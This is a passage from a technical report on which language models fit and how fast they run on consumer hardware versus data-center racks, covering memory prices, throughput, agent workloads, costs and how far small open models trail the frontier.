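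Mixture-of-experts models suit this technique well. In the 120-billion-parameter example, the machine uses only the 6 billion active parameters for each token, which take about 3 GB at 4 bits, instead of the full 65 GB of weights. The software can keep the KV cache and the parts of the model used for every token on the card, and put the rest in system memory. The model needs about 68 GB, so it fits on a PC with a 32 GB card and 64 GB of system memory, which has 96 GB in total.

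The main drawback of using system memory is speed, because it is slower than the card's own memory and the link between the two is slower still. Epoch AI counts only models whose weights fit entirely on the card, so models above its 40-billion-parameter ceiling can still run, but more slowly. The patient user described earlier, who gets 5 tokens per second from a very large model, also relies on ordinary system memory. Software can also read weights from a disk as it needs them, but this is much slower than using system memory.

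Some newer desktops have one memory shared by the processor and the graphics chip, instead of a separate memory for each. Apple sells the Mac Studio, a small desktop computer, with up to 512 GB of shared memory (Apple, 2026). Apple markets it partly for running very large language models without a cloud service.

### What a buyer can get in 2026

The table compares NVIDIA's top gaming card with several versions of the Mac Studio. The memory sizes and the Mac bandwidths come from the manufacturers, and the card's bandwidth from HotHardware. The card's price is the August median in Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026). Most of the Mac prices come from Daring Fireball's *Memory and Storage Configurations and Pricing for the New Mac Minis* (2026), which rounds them slightly, and the price of the 512 GB version comes from TechRadar's *Apple will now sell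 you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026).

| Device | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price | Largest model at 4 bits (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | $4,700 | about 40 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 64 GB | 0.6 TB/s | $3,200 | about 85 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 0.6 TB/s | $4,800 | about 200 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 96 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $5,500 | about 145 billion |
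| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $9,500 | about 440 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $22,300 | 900 billion to 1 trillion |

Epoch AI estimated the RTX 5090's limit. The Mac limits are calculated from Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per weight and its allowances for cache and working space, plus 8 GB for the operating system and other programs. A trillion-parameter model is borderline on the largest Mac. Kimi K2.6 fits if its weights take exactly half a byte each, because its cache is small, but it leaves little room for anything else.

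The gaming card and the 128 GB Mac Studio cost nearly the same, although the Mac is a complete computer and the card still needs one. The Mac has four times the memory and can hold a model five times as large, but the card reads its memory about three times as fast. A buyer on a fixed budget therefore has to choose between running a larger model and running a smaller one faster.

Cheaper machines can also hold useful models. A Mac mini costs about $1,300 with 32 GB of memory and about $2,700 with 64 GB. An RTX 5060 Ti gaming card with 16 GB had a median price of $805 in August and could hold a model of about 13 billion parameters under the same assumptions. Above the RTX 5090, NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that Wccftech (2026) lists at $13,250. Its 96 GB of memory is enough for the 120-billion-parameter example, but calling it "consumer hardware" is a stretch.

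### How the memory shortage affects the limit

A shortage of memory chips has made local AI considerably more expensive. In March 2025, according to TechRadar, a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499, including $4,000 for upgrading from 96 GB. The same upgrade now costs $15,500. Its price per added gigabyte has risen from about $10 to $37.

Apple withdrew the 512 GB memory option in March 2026 and the 256 GB option by May, leaving only 96 GB on its top model at the time. The larger sizes returned with the M5 Ultra, but early buyers of the 512 GB version faced a wait until late November or early December.

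Gaming cards have become more expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) reports that the RTX 5090 has never sold below its launch price. Club386 found that the card's median price rose from $4,300 to $4,700 between June and August. Over the same two months, the price of the RTX 5060 Ti rose by 39% for the 16 GB version and 13% for the 8 GB version, but Club386 cautions that price increases don't consistently follow memory size across the whole range. TechSpot also cites reports that RTX 5090 supply is severely constrained.

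The shortage raises the price of new machines that can run large models at home, but it doesn't affect machines people already own. Someone who bought a 512 GB Mac Studio in 2025 for $9,499 can still run any open-weight model that fits on it, including models released since. The limit on model size for new buyers could also return quickly to its earlier level if memory prices fall.

### What the memory test excludes

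A regulator therefore can't treat "runs on consumer hardware" as a fixed property of a model, because it depends on how much the owner will spend, how much quality they will give up and how long they will wait. The 120-billion-parameter example does not fit on an RTX 5090 alone, runs slowly on the same card with enough system memory, and fits completely in a $4,800 desktop. A rule that exempted or banned models based on whether they fit on consumer hardware would have to specify the memory, precision and text length, and a new product could make the rule out of date.

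Few open-weight models are too large for consumer hardware if the budget is generous. Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI ranked in May 2026 as the most capable open model on its index, barely fits on a desktop that anyone can order for $22,300. Larger open-weight models may need several machines, and Apple already promotes connecting Mac Studios to pool their memory.

Outsiders can't run closed models on their own hardware because they don't have the weights, but size alone may not be much of an obstacle. Developers of leading closed models generally don't publish model sizes, but Epoch AI's data list the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 900 GB, which would fit in the memory of two of the largest Mac Studios, at a cost of roughly $45,000. If someone stole and published the weights of such a model, private buyers could afford the memory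 to hold it.

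## How fast a model runs on consumer and data-center hardware

Once a model fits in a machine's memory, its speed depends mainly on how quickly the chip does arithmetic and how quickly it reads its memory. In its exercise on a possible shortage of computing power, Epoch AI estimates both times for each stage of inference and takes the longer one:

time = max(arithmetic time, memory-reading time)

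The shorter time mostly drops out because a chip can calculate with one part of the model while it fetches the next.

In prefill, the hardware fetches each weight once for the whole prompt, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. Each active weight takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 32 billion active parameters needs 64 billion operations per token, or about 500 trillion for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

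During decoding, each fetch of the active weights is used for only one token. The machine does just 64 billion operations per fetch, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

A model can process a prompt much faster than it generates an answer. In a test by the AI bench, a small independent benchmarking site, a laptop with Apple's M5 Max chip running a 27-billion-parameter model processed prompts at 686 tokens per second and generated answers at 20.3.

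### The ceiling for a single user

Because decode mostly waits for memory, bandwidth sets an upper limit on per-user speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

A 32-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter has 16 GB of weights. The RTX 5090 reads 1.8 TB per second from memory, so it can read those weights about 112 times a second. If each token requires one full read of the weights, the card can generate at most about 112 tokens per second.

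| Model at 4 bits | Read per token | Machine | Bandwidth | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, all active | 16 GB | RTX 5090 | 1.8 TB/s | 112 |
| 120 billion, 6 billion active | 3 GB | Mac Studio, M5 Max | 0.6 TB/s | 200 |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion active | 16 GB | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 1.2 TB/s | 75 |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion active | 16 GB | Desktop with slower memory | 0.8 TB/s | 50 |

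The trillion-parameter model has the proportions of Kimi K2.6. It needs over 30 times as much memory as the 32-billion-parameter model but reads the same amount per token, because both have 32 billion active parameters. If all its parameters were active, the M5 Ultra's ceiling would be 2.4 tokens per second instead of 75. Large models are usable on desktops mostly because many are mixture-of-experts models.

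The formula also explains how the patient user described earlier gets 5 tokens per second from a very large model. At 16 GB per token, that speed requires 80 GB per second of bandwidth, less than a twentieth of the gaming card's.

Real ceilings are somewhat lower because the machine also has to read the KV cache for every token. With 8,000 tokens of text in the wide cache described earlier, and including the scaling factors for the weights, the 32-billion-parameter model reads 24 GB per token. This lowers its ceiling on the RTX 5090 from 112 to 75 tokens per second.

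For one user, a data-center chip is faster than consumer hardware, but the difference in speed is smaller than the difference in price. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would write 10 to 11 tokens per second on an Apple M4 Max and about 90 on an H100, which costs twenty times as much.

### Measured speeds on consumer hardware

Published tests of single-user speed come mostly from small websites and individual enthusiasts, so they are best treated as rough indications. CodeSOTA (2026), a benchmark site, lists 48 tokens per second for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on an RTX 5090. *Verifying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on RTX 5090* (2026) reports 214 tokens per second on the same card for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. The table compares these results with the laptop result and includes speed ceilings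 calculated from the weights alone, assuming 4 bits per weight for the mixture-of-experts model.

| Machine and model | Ceiling | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 billion parameters, 4 bits | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| RTX 5090, 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 1,200 | 214 | 18% |
| M5 Max laptop, 27 billion parameters, 6 bits | 30 | 20 | 68% |

The first row deserves particular caution because CodeSOTA also lists 165 tokens per second for Mistral 7B at 16 bits on this card. That model has at least 14 GB of weights, which limits it to about 130 tokens per second. Either the figure is wrong or the test used a technique not described on the page.

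The mixture-of-experts model is fast, but it runs far below the speed that the card's memory bandwidth would allow. The card can read the 1.5 GB of weights needed for each token in less than a millisecond, but each token took almost 5 milliseconds, so most of the time was spent on something other than reading weights. Shrinking the active part of a model therefore brings diminishing returns.

Software settings can affect speed as much as the card does. The same author initially got only 18 tokens per second from a newer version of the model, until finding the cause.

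The machines differ more in how fast they read a prompt than in how fast they write an answer. According to the AI bench, the M5 Max laptop read prompts about a tenth as fast as an RTX 5090. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) tested three NVIDIA gaming cards with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and prompts of 8,192 tokens. The first word of an answer appeared after 0.45 seconds on the RTX 5090 and after 9.7 seconds on the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti.

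### What batching does for a data-center rack

Epoch AI calculates the gain from batching for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request.

The rack has to read up to 500 GB of weights for each step of decode. At 576 TB per second that takes 0.87 milliseconds, or 0.87 seconds for all 1,000 tokens, however many users share the batch. Each user then adds about 0.5 milliseconds of reading for their own KV cache, and about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic for prefill and decode together. The rack can do one user's prefill arithmetic while it reads memory for another's decode, so the total is again the longer of the two times:

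time for a batch of B users = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

| Users in the batch | Time to write 1,000 tokens for each | Per-user speed (tokens per second) | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 300 | 1.02 s | 980 | 294,000 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 770 | 667,000 |
| 3,000 | 4.50 s | 220 | 667,000 |

Going from 100 users to 300 almost triples throughput and slows each user by only 10%. Past about 870 users, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding users slows each one without increasing total throughput.

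No real rack is this fast. Epoch AI's fuller version of the calculation, which adds speculative decoding, gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second, still on the assumption that the hardware runs at its rated speed. To correct for this assumption, Epoch AI used results from InferenceX, a public set of inference tests that the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis runs on real chips (*About InferenceX*).

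Epoch AI took 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. For each run it predicted the wait for the first token and the time for each later one, then adjusted three numbers until the predictions matched the measurements as well as possible:

- The chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed.
- They reached 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, a figure that also absorbs the time they spent sending data to each other.
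- Each token took an extra 5 milliseconds regardless of batch size.

With these corrections, the rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second. That would serve about 11,000 simultaneous users at 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable speed.

The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Before the corrections, the model overestimated the speeds measured in the tests by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The highest-throughput tests also used systems much smaller than a full rack. The figure is probably good enough for comparisons where the gap is a factor of a thousand, but not for those with small gaps.

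The 5-millisecond delay also limits how fast a rack can generate text for one person. If each step produces one token, one user can get at most 200 tokens per second, even with the whole rack to themselves. Speculative decoding can raise that limit, but the rack's advantage over a desktop is still far smaller when serving one user than when serving thousands.

### How many desktops match one rack

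The largest Mac Studio runs at no more than 75 tokens per second, so it would take about 5,300 of them to match the rack's 400,000. At $22,300 each, they would cost almost $120 million. Matching the rack with the slower desktop in the first table would take 8,000 machines.

The rack has only 480 times the Mac's memory bandwidth. The remaining factor of 11 comes from batching.

The desktop's 75 tokens per second is a theoretical limit for one user and covers only writing, while the rack's 400,000 is an estimate of real throughput that includes reading an 8,000-token prompt for every 1,000 tokens of answer, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If the desktop read prompts as fast as the M5 Max laptop did with its 27-billion-parameter model, it would take about 12 seconds to read the prompt and 13 to write the answer, for an overall rate of 40 answer tokens per second. Matching the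 rack would then take 10,000 desktops. The M5 Ultra can probably read prompts faster than the laptop chip, but it won't reach its theoretical writing speed.

Batching on the desktop would lower the number again, though probably not by much for this model. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens tend to need different parts of the model, so in a small batch each extra user adds more weights to read. Epoch AI finds that this effect lasts until a batch has roughly 100 users. The Mac also has almost no memory left for the users' caches once it has loaded Kimi K2.6.

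Smaller models leave room for batching on consumer hardware too. Qwen3-8B at 4 bits can generate at most about 440 tokens per second for a single user on an RTX 5090. With short prompts and 64 simultaneous requests, Knoop and Holtmann measured a total of 4,678 tokens per second on the card, or about 73 per request. The total peaked at 6,894 with more simultaneous requests. One gaming card can therefore serve a small office if a model of this size is good enough.

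### Why long texts slow everything down

Epoch AI's estimate of how much output the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce with Kimi K2.6 depends heavily on input length.

| Input tokens per request | Worldwide output (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The input in the last row is 16 times as long as in the first, but output falls by a factor of 40. Part of the reason is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. With 16 times as many tokens, and about 16 times as many earlier tokens to relate each one to, attention takes roughly 256 times as much arithmetic.

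The KV cache also slows decode. With a context of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 needs 4.5 GB of cache per user, so with 870 users the rack would read 3.9 TB of cache for every step, nearly eight times the size of the weights. Batching doesn't reduce these cache reads.

Throughput on consumer cards also falls as prompts get longer, over a smaller range. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests of Qwen3-8B on the RTX 5090, it fell from 411 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts to 232 with 16,000-token prompts. GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, fell from 203 tokens per second at 16,000 tokens to 100 at 32,000.

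Epoch AI's estimate is probably too pessimistic for agents because it treats every request as new. Agents send nearly the same text again at each step and can reuse most of the cache.

### What agents demand of the hardware

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built the benchmark in *AgentX* from real agent traffic at SemiAnalysis. They recorded more than 8,000 sessions in which colleagues used coding agents such as Claude Code, then selected 393 to replay on different chips. The replay keeps the length and timing of each request but replaces the private text with filler.

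The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. More than 95% of the input can come from the cache, because it repeats what the agent sent before. Between requests, the agent typically spent about four seconds using a tool, such as running a program. In about 44% of the sessions, the agent also started sub-agents, which work on parts of the task in parallel.

One such step would take the M5 Max laptop about 32 seconds if 95% of the input is in the cache. The laptop would read about 7,100 new tokens in 10 seconds, at 686 tokens per second, and then write 444 tokens in 22 seconds. A session of 100 steps would take almost an hour, not counting the time spent running tools. This estimate is optimistic because the AI bench measured those speeds with a context of 16,000 tokens, and longer contexts are slower. If the laptop lost its cache, it would need three and a half minutes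 to read the whole input again.

A data-center service that starts answering after 2 seconds and writes 90 tokens per second would take about 7 seconds for each step and 12 minutes for all 100. Quilici and colleagues expect the slower responses from most production services to start within 0.2 to 5 seconds.

The gaming card is limited by memory instead. With a 32-billion-parameter model loaded, an RTX 5090 has room for about 100,000 tokens of cache even in the narrow design, so the median request wouldn't fit. By comparison, Quilici and colleagues estimate that a server with NVIDIA's B300 chips held about 43 million tokens of cache in its fast memory while serving 384 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

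Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark with shorter inputs. The benchmark replays coding sessions in which open-weight models fixed problems in public software projects. The average input is about 27,000 tokens, and the median output is around 150, according to the *AA-AgentPerf* results page. Input lengths differ between the two benchmarks partly because of the software around the model. Quilici and colleagues point out that Claude Code adds a lot of context of its own, and they recorded heavy users. An agent built to send less text would be much easier to run at home.

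AA-AgentPerf plots the speed each agent receives against the throughput of the whole system. This prevents a company from advertising a high throughput that it reaches only by making every agent run very slowly. At launch, the lowest service level for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 20 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis, which bases its levels on what commercial services offer.

Data-center chips differ widely on both benchmarks. NVIDIA says its GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt on AA-AgentPerf as its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. On AgentX, NVIDIA claims up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 server for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

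These are a vendor's best cases, and software explains part of the gap. Quilici and colleagues note that developers haven't focused on tuning Kimi K3 for the Hopper chips, and Artificial Analysis warns that the H200 may be capable of more than its result suggests, since no vendor submitted that setup. NVIDIA also claims that its new Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, but its *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* says that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result.

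Neither benchmark includes results for a gaming card. The closest card is the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that SemiAnalysis lists among its hardware, but the card's entries are blank in the AgentX comparisons for the large Qwen3.5 model.

### Pooling consumer machines

One way to use several gaming cards together is to run a copy of the model on each, if it fits, and have each card answer different requests. The cards then don't need to communicate. CloudRift, a company that rents out graphics cards, tested this setup with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in *RTX 4090 vs RTX 5090 vs RTX PRO 6000*. One RTX 5090 produced 4,570 tokens per second and four produced 12,744, or 2.8 times as many.

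If a model is too big for one card, the owner has to split it. Knoop and Holtmann divided every layer between two RTX 5090 cards, which exchanged results at each layer over the computer's ordinary internal connection. Adding the second card raised throughput by 29% for Qwen3-8B and by 14% for a 12-billion-parameter model. With many short agent requests, two cards were slower than one, at 1,492 tokens per second compared with 1,683. The main benefit was the extra memory, which let the pair handle texts twice as long.

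Splitting a model over the internet is harder still. The usual method gives each machine a block of consecutive layers, so every token passes through all the machines in turn. The machines then exchange much less data, but each hop adds delay, and the model can't start the next token until the last machine has finished.

Suppose four machines each hold a quarter of a model, and a message takes 60 milliseconds to travel from one to the next. That is about the delay between the east and west coasts of the United States, according to *DeServe* (2025). Each token makes four hops, including the one back to the start, so it takes at least 240 milliseconds. Each user therefore gets at most about 4 tokens per second, however fast the cards are. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 25 tokens per second.

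While one request is in transit, the machines can work on others, so throughput needn't fall as far as per-user speed. The loss is still large with ordinary software. *DeServe* measured 58% less throughput when the machines sharing a model were spread across the United States than when they were in one place. It also notes that a 70-billion-parameter model that fits on two H100s needs eight RTX 4090s, and each extra machine can add another network hop.

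Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed *Parallax*, software that reduces this overhead by using as few machines as possible for each copy of the model and keeping them in the same region. They tested it on seven high-end gaming machines (five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s) in separate data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds over public networks. Running a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 16 bits, the machines completed up to 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system. They would probably complete fewer over home connections.

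Slow links also rule out some techniques that data centers use. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents another such system, BloomBee, which compresses the data that machines exchange. The paper found that speculative decoding can slow inference over the internet, because the small model has to send all its draft tokens across the link.

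These losses apply only to models that don't fit on one machine. At 4 bits, the Qwen model in the *Parallax* test fits on a single RTX 5090, so the five card owners could each run a copy without connecting their machines. A thousand people with gaming cards have a lot of computing power for small models, but they can't easily combine it to run a very large one quickly.

### Cost and energy per million tokens

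The same gap appears in costs. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the full cost of owning a GB200 chip at $1.86 an hour for a very large buyer, so a rack of 72 costs $134 an hour. At 400,000 tokens per second, the rack generates 1.44 billion tokens an hour, at about $0.09 per million.

The largest Mac Studio costs $0.64 an hour if the owner spreads its price over four years of nonstop use. Running Kimi K2.6 at its maximum of 75 tokens per second, it would generate a million tokens for $2.40 plus electricity. At a more realistic 40 tokens per second, the cost is $4.40, nearly 50 times the rack's. An owner who used it for only an hour a day would pay 24 times as much per token.

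The rack's $0.09 is a best case that holds only if every chip is busy around the clock. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.6, charges $4.00 per million output tokens, and Epoch AI guesses that this is close to Moonshot's costs. If so, the advantage of a real service over a busy desktop is much smaller than a factor of 50.

For agents running Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, SemiAnalysis gives costs of $0.010 to $0.051 per million tokens on B300 chips, depending on per-user speed, and $0.078 to $0.112 on H100s. These figures are far lower than costs per output token because they also count input tokens, most of which come from the cache at little cost. If an agent sends about 300 tokens for each one it receives, as the AgentX medians suggest, the B300 figures correspond to roughly $3 to $15 per million output tokens.

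Energy per token also depends strongly on batching and text length. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that larger batches and longer answers can lower the energy per token on H100 and H200 chips, because they spread fixed energy use over more tokens. Knoop and Holtmann measured a wide range of energy per token for Qwen3-8B on one RTX 5090, a gaming card.

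| Workload | Energy per million output tokens | Electricity at $0.12 per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, 128 simultaneous requests | 12.6 Wh | $0.0015 |
| 8,000-token prompts | 239 Wh | $0.029 |
| 32,000-token prompts | 1,146 Wh | $0.138 |

Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, measured a setup closer to ordinary home use, a popular program for running models locally on an older RTX 4060 Ti. The most efficient model, with half a billion parameters, used 0.27 joules per token, or about 76 Wh per million tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model used up to 8.6 times as much, about 650 Wh per million tokens. That is about 50 times Knoop and Holtmann's lowest figure for a model of similar size, probably mostly because of batching.

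Newer data-center chips also use less energy per token. On the AgentX workload with Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis reports 4.9 to 28 million tokens per second per megawatt for the GB200 rack, or 10 to 57 Wh per million tokens. Its figures for the H200 work out to 45 to 144 Wh. These token totals also consist mostly of cached input, so they can't be compared directly with the gaming-card figures.

The price of the card matters more to a home user than the cost of electricity. Knoop and Holtmann calculated that a $2,000 RTX 5090 pays for itself in 292 days if it replaces a cheap cloud model, GPT-5 nano, at 30 million tokens a day. At the August 2026 price of $4,700, that would take almost two years, or more than 50 years at a million tokens a day, which is still a lot for one person. Few individuals would buy the card just to save on cloud fees, so buyers are more likely to want privacy, control over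 the model or a good gaming card.

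## How far consumer-runnable models trail the frontier

Models that fit on a gaming card are weaker than the best models of their day, known as frontier models. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of a smaller or more open model that performs about as well. The lag limits how long a rule can keep a capability inside monitored data centers.

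### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on a single top gaming card lag behind the frontier. It counted a model as runnable if it had at most 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's best card, or at most 40 billion after the RTX 5090 replaced it. It fitted one trend line to the scores of the best small open-weight models and another to those of the best models overall, and calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

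| Measure | What it captures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | combined score on several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

In a typical example of the gap, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI released o1, which scored 75%.

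The agreement between the three shorter lags is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Artificial Analysis index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions, fits that warning. But small models were catching up there too, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

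The limits on model size could make the estimated lag too long or too short. Offloading or heavier quantization would let consumer hardware run larger models and shorten the lag modestly, while long texts would require smaller models and lengthen it.

### Small models in 2026

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed no newer edition of the study as of late October 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on the ECI. It is the hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to fit on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 about 11 months earlier, at the end of March 2025.

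This is only one model, and its score is uncertain (141 to 151). A 4-bit copy run at home may also perform slightly worse than the hosted version. Still, an 11-month lag is near the top of the range from 2025, so the result is not evidence that the lag has shrunk.

It is harder to tell how far newer small models trail the frontier. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its closed flagship to run on one gaming card. AI Central's *Agents Leave the Cloud* reports that Muse Glimmer beat similar-sized models from Alibaba and Google on several tests of tool use, but that Alibaba's model did better on sustained coding and operating a computer. Meta ran these tests itself, and an independent assessment by Artificial Analysis was less favorable. The comparisons also don't show which older frontier model Muse Glimmer equals.

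A September 2026 Mozilla report compares open models by the hardware they need. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 40, about 23 points below. The article doesn't specify whether that processor is a gaming card or a data-center chip, which has far more memory, so the gap for a gaming card would be at least as large.

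Good scores also don't guarantee that a model works well at home. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B takes up about 17 GB at 4 bits and scores well for its size, but Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that with long contexts, an RTX 5090 took roughly 30 minutes to start answering. The testers blamed the software, a popular program for running models locally, and switched to another. A home user who didn't know to switch would find this recent model too slow to use on long documents.

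### The lag of open-weight models of any size

The lag is shorter without the size limit. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI, between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark data, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The 8-point gap suggests a lag of about seven months, since the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

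The measured lag depends even more on the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each score threshold, such as 50% or 55%, it counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass. The lag is 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Part of the difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions private, and those companies sometimes run the models badly.

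Governments have looked most closely at hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on its own cyber index.

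The most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, 2026, a shorter lag than in earlier estimates. It put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### Why the consumer lag is longer

A model on a gaming card has to be small as well as open. The studies use different measures, so subtracting one study's lag from another's doesn't show how much each requirement adds to the lag, but the ECI scores from February 2026 give a rough idea.

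| Model | Availability | Parameters | ECI | Points below the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | not public | 156.6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open weights | about 1 trillion | 148.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | hosted version of a small open model | 35 billion | 144.9 | 11.7 |

Here, more than two-thirds of the gap is between the best closed model and the best open one, and the rest is between the large open model and the small one. The scores are too uncertain to give exact shares. But if the pattern is right, whether companies publish their models' weights affects the consumer lag more than how much memory gaming cards have.

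Expensive desktops trail the frontier by less than gaming cards do. The $22,300 Mac Studio had just enough memory to hold Kimi K2.6, the leading open model in spring 2026, so its owner was then only as far behind the frontier as open models in general. Kimi K2.6's successor, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware. Holding it would require four of those Mac Studios, at about $89,000. If leading open models keep growing faster than desktop memory, the lag on desktops will move closer to the lag on gaming cards.

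### The argument that small budgets will catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of large budgets will eventually shrink, even if the richest developers keep increasing their spending much faster than everyone else. Their argument relies on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They take a formula from earlier research on how loss falls with training compute:

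loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C<sup>−0.155</sup>

C is the number of FLOP used in training, and no amount of computing can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each one removes less in absolute terms than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier developer who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, better hardware increases computing per dollar 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective each year. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. If $1,000 initially buys 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, the formula gives the following gaps.

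| Years since the budgets were equal | Frontier's advantage in compute | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | about 45 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | over 100 billion times | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after just over three years and then closes, although the frontier developer's compute advantage keeps growing. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

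The paper also considers someone who runs models but doesn't train them, and who can afford a fixed price per token. This is closer to a gaming-card owner's situation. Falling prices suggest that this person can run a model effectively nine times larger each year. Under the paper's scaling rules, training a model ten times as large takes about 100 times the compute, so the gap closes much faster than it does for the meek developer. Eventually this person can run the frontier model, though a private owner can do so only if someone releases the weights.

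The conclusion about capability also assumes that both developers have access to the same data and algorithms, and that small differences in loss mean small differences in ability. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that this always holds. Models increasingly learn by trial and error or from text that other models generate, not only by imitating human writing, and the researchers are unsure whether their results apply to such models. A slight edge might also decide a contest between opponents, such as attackers and defenders. The large developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps that must all succeed.

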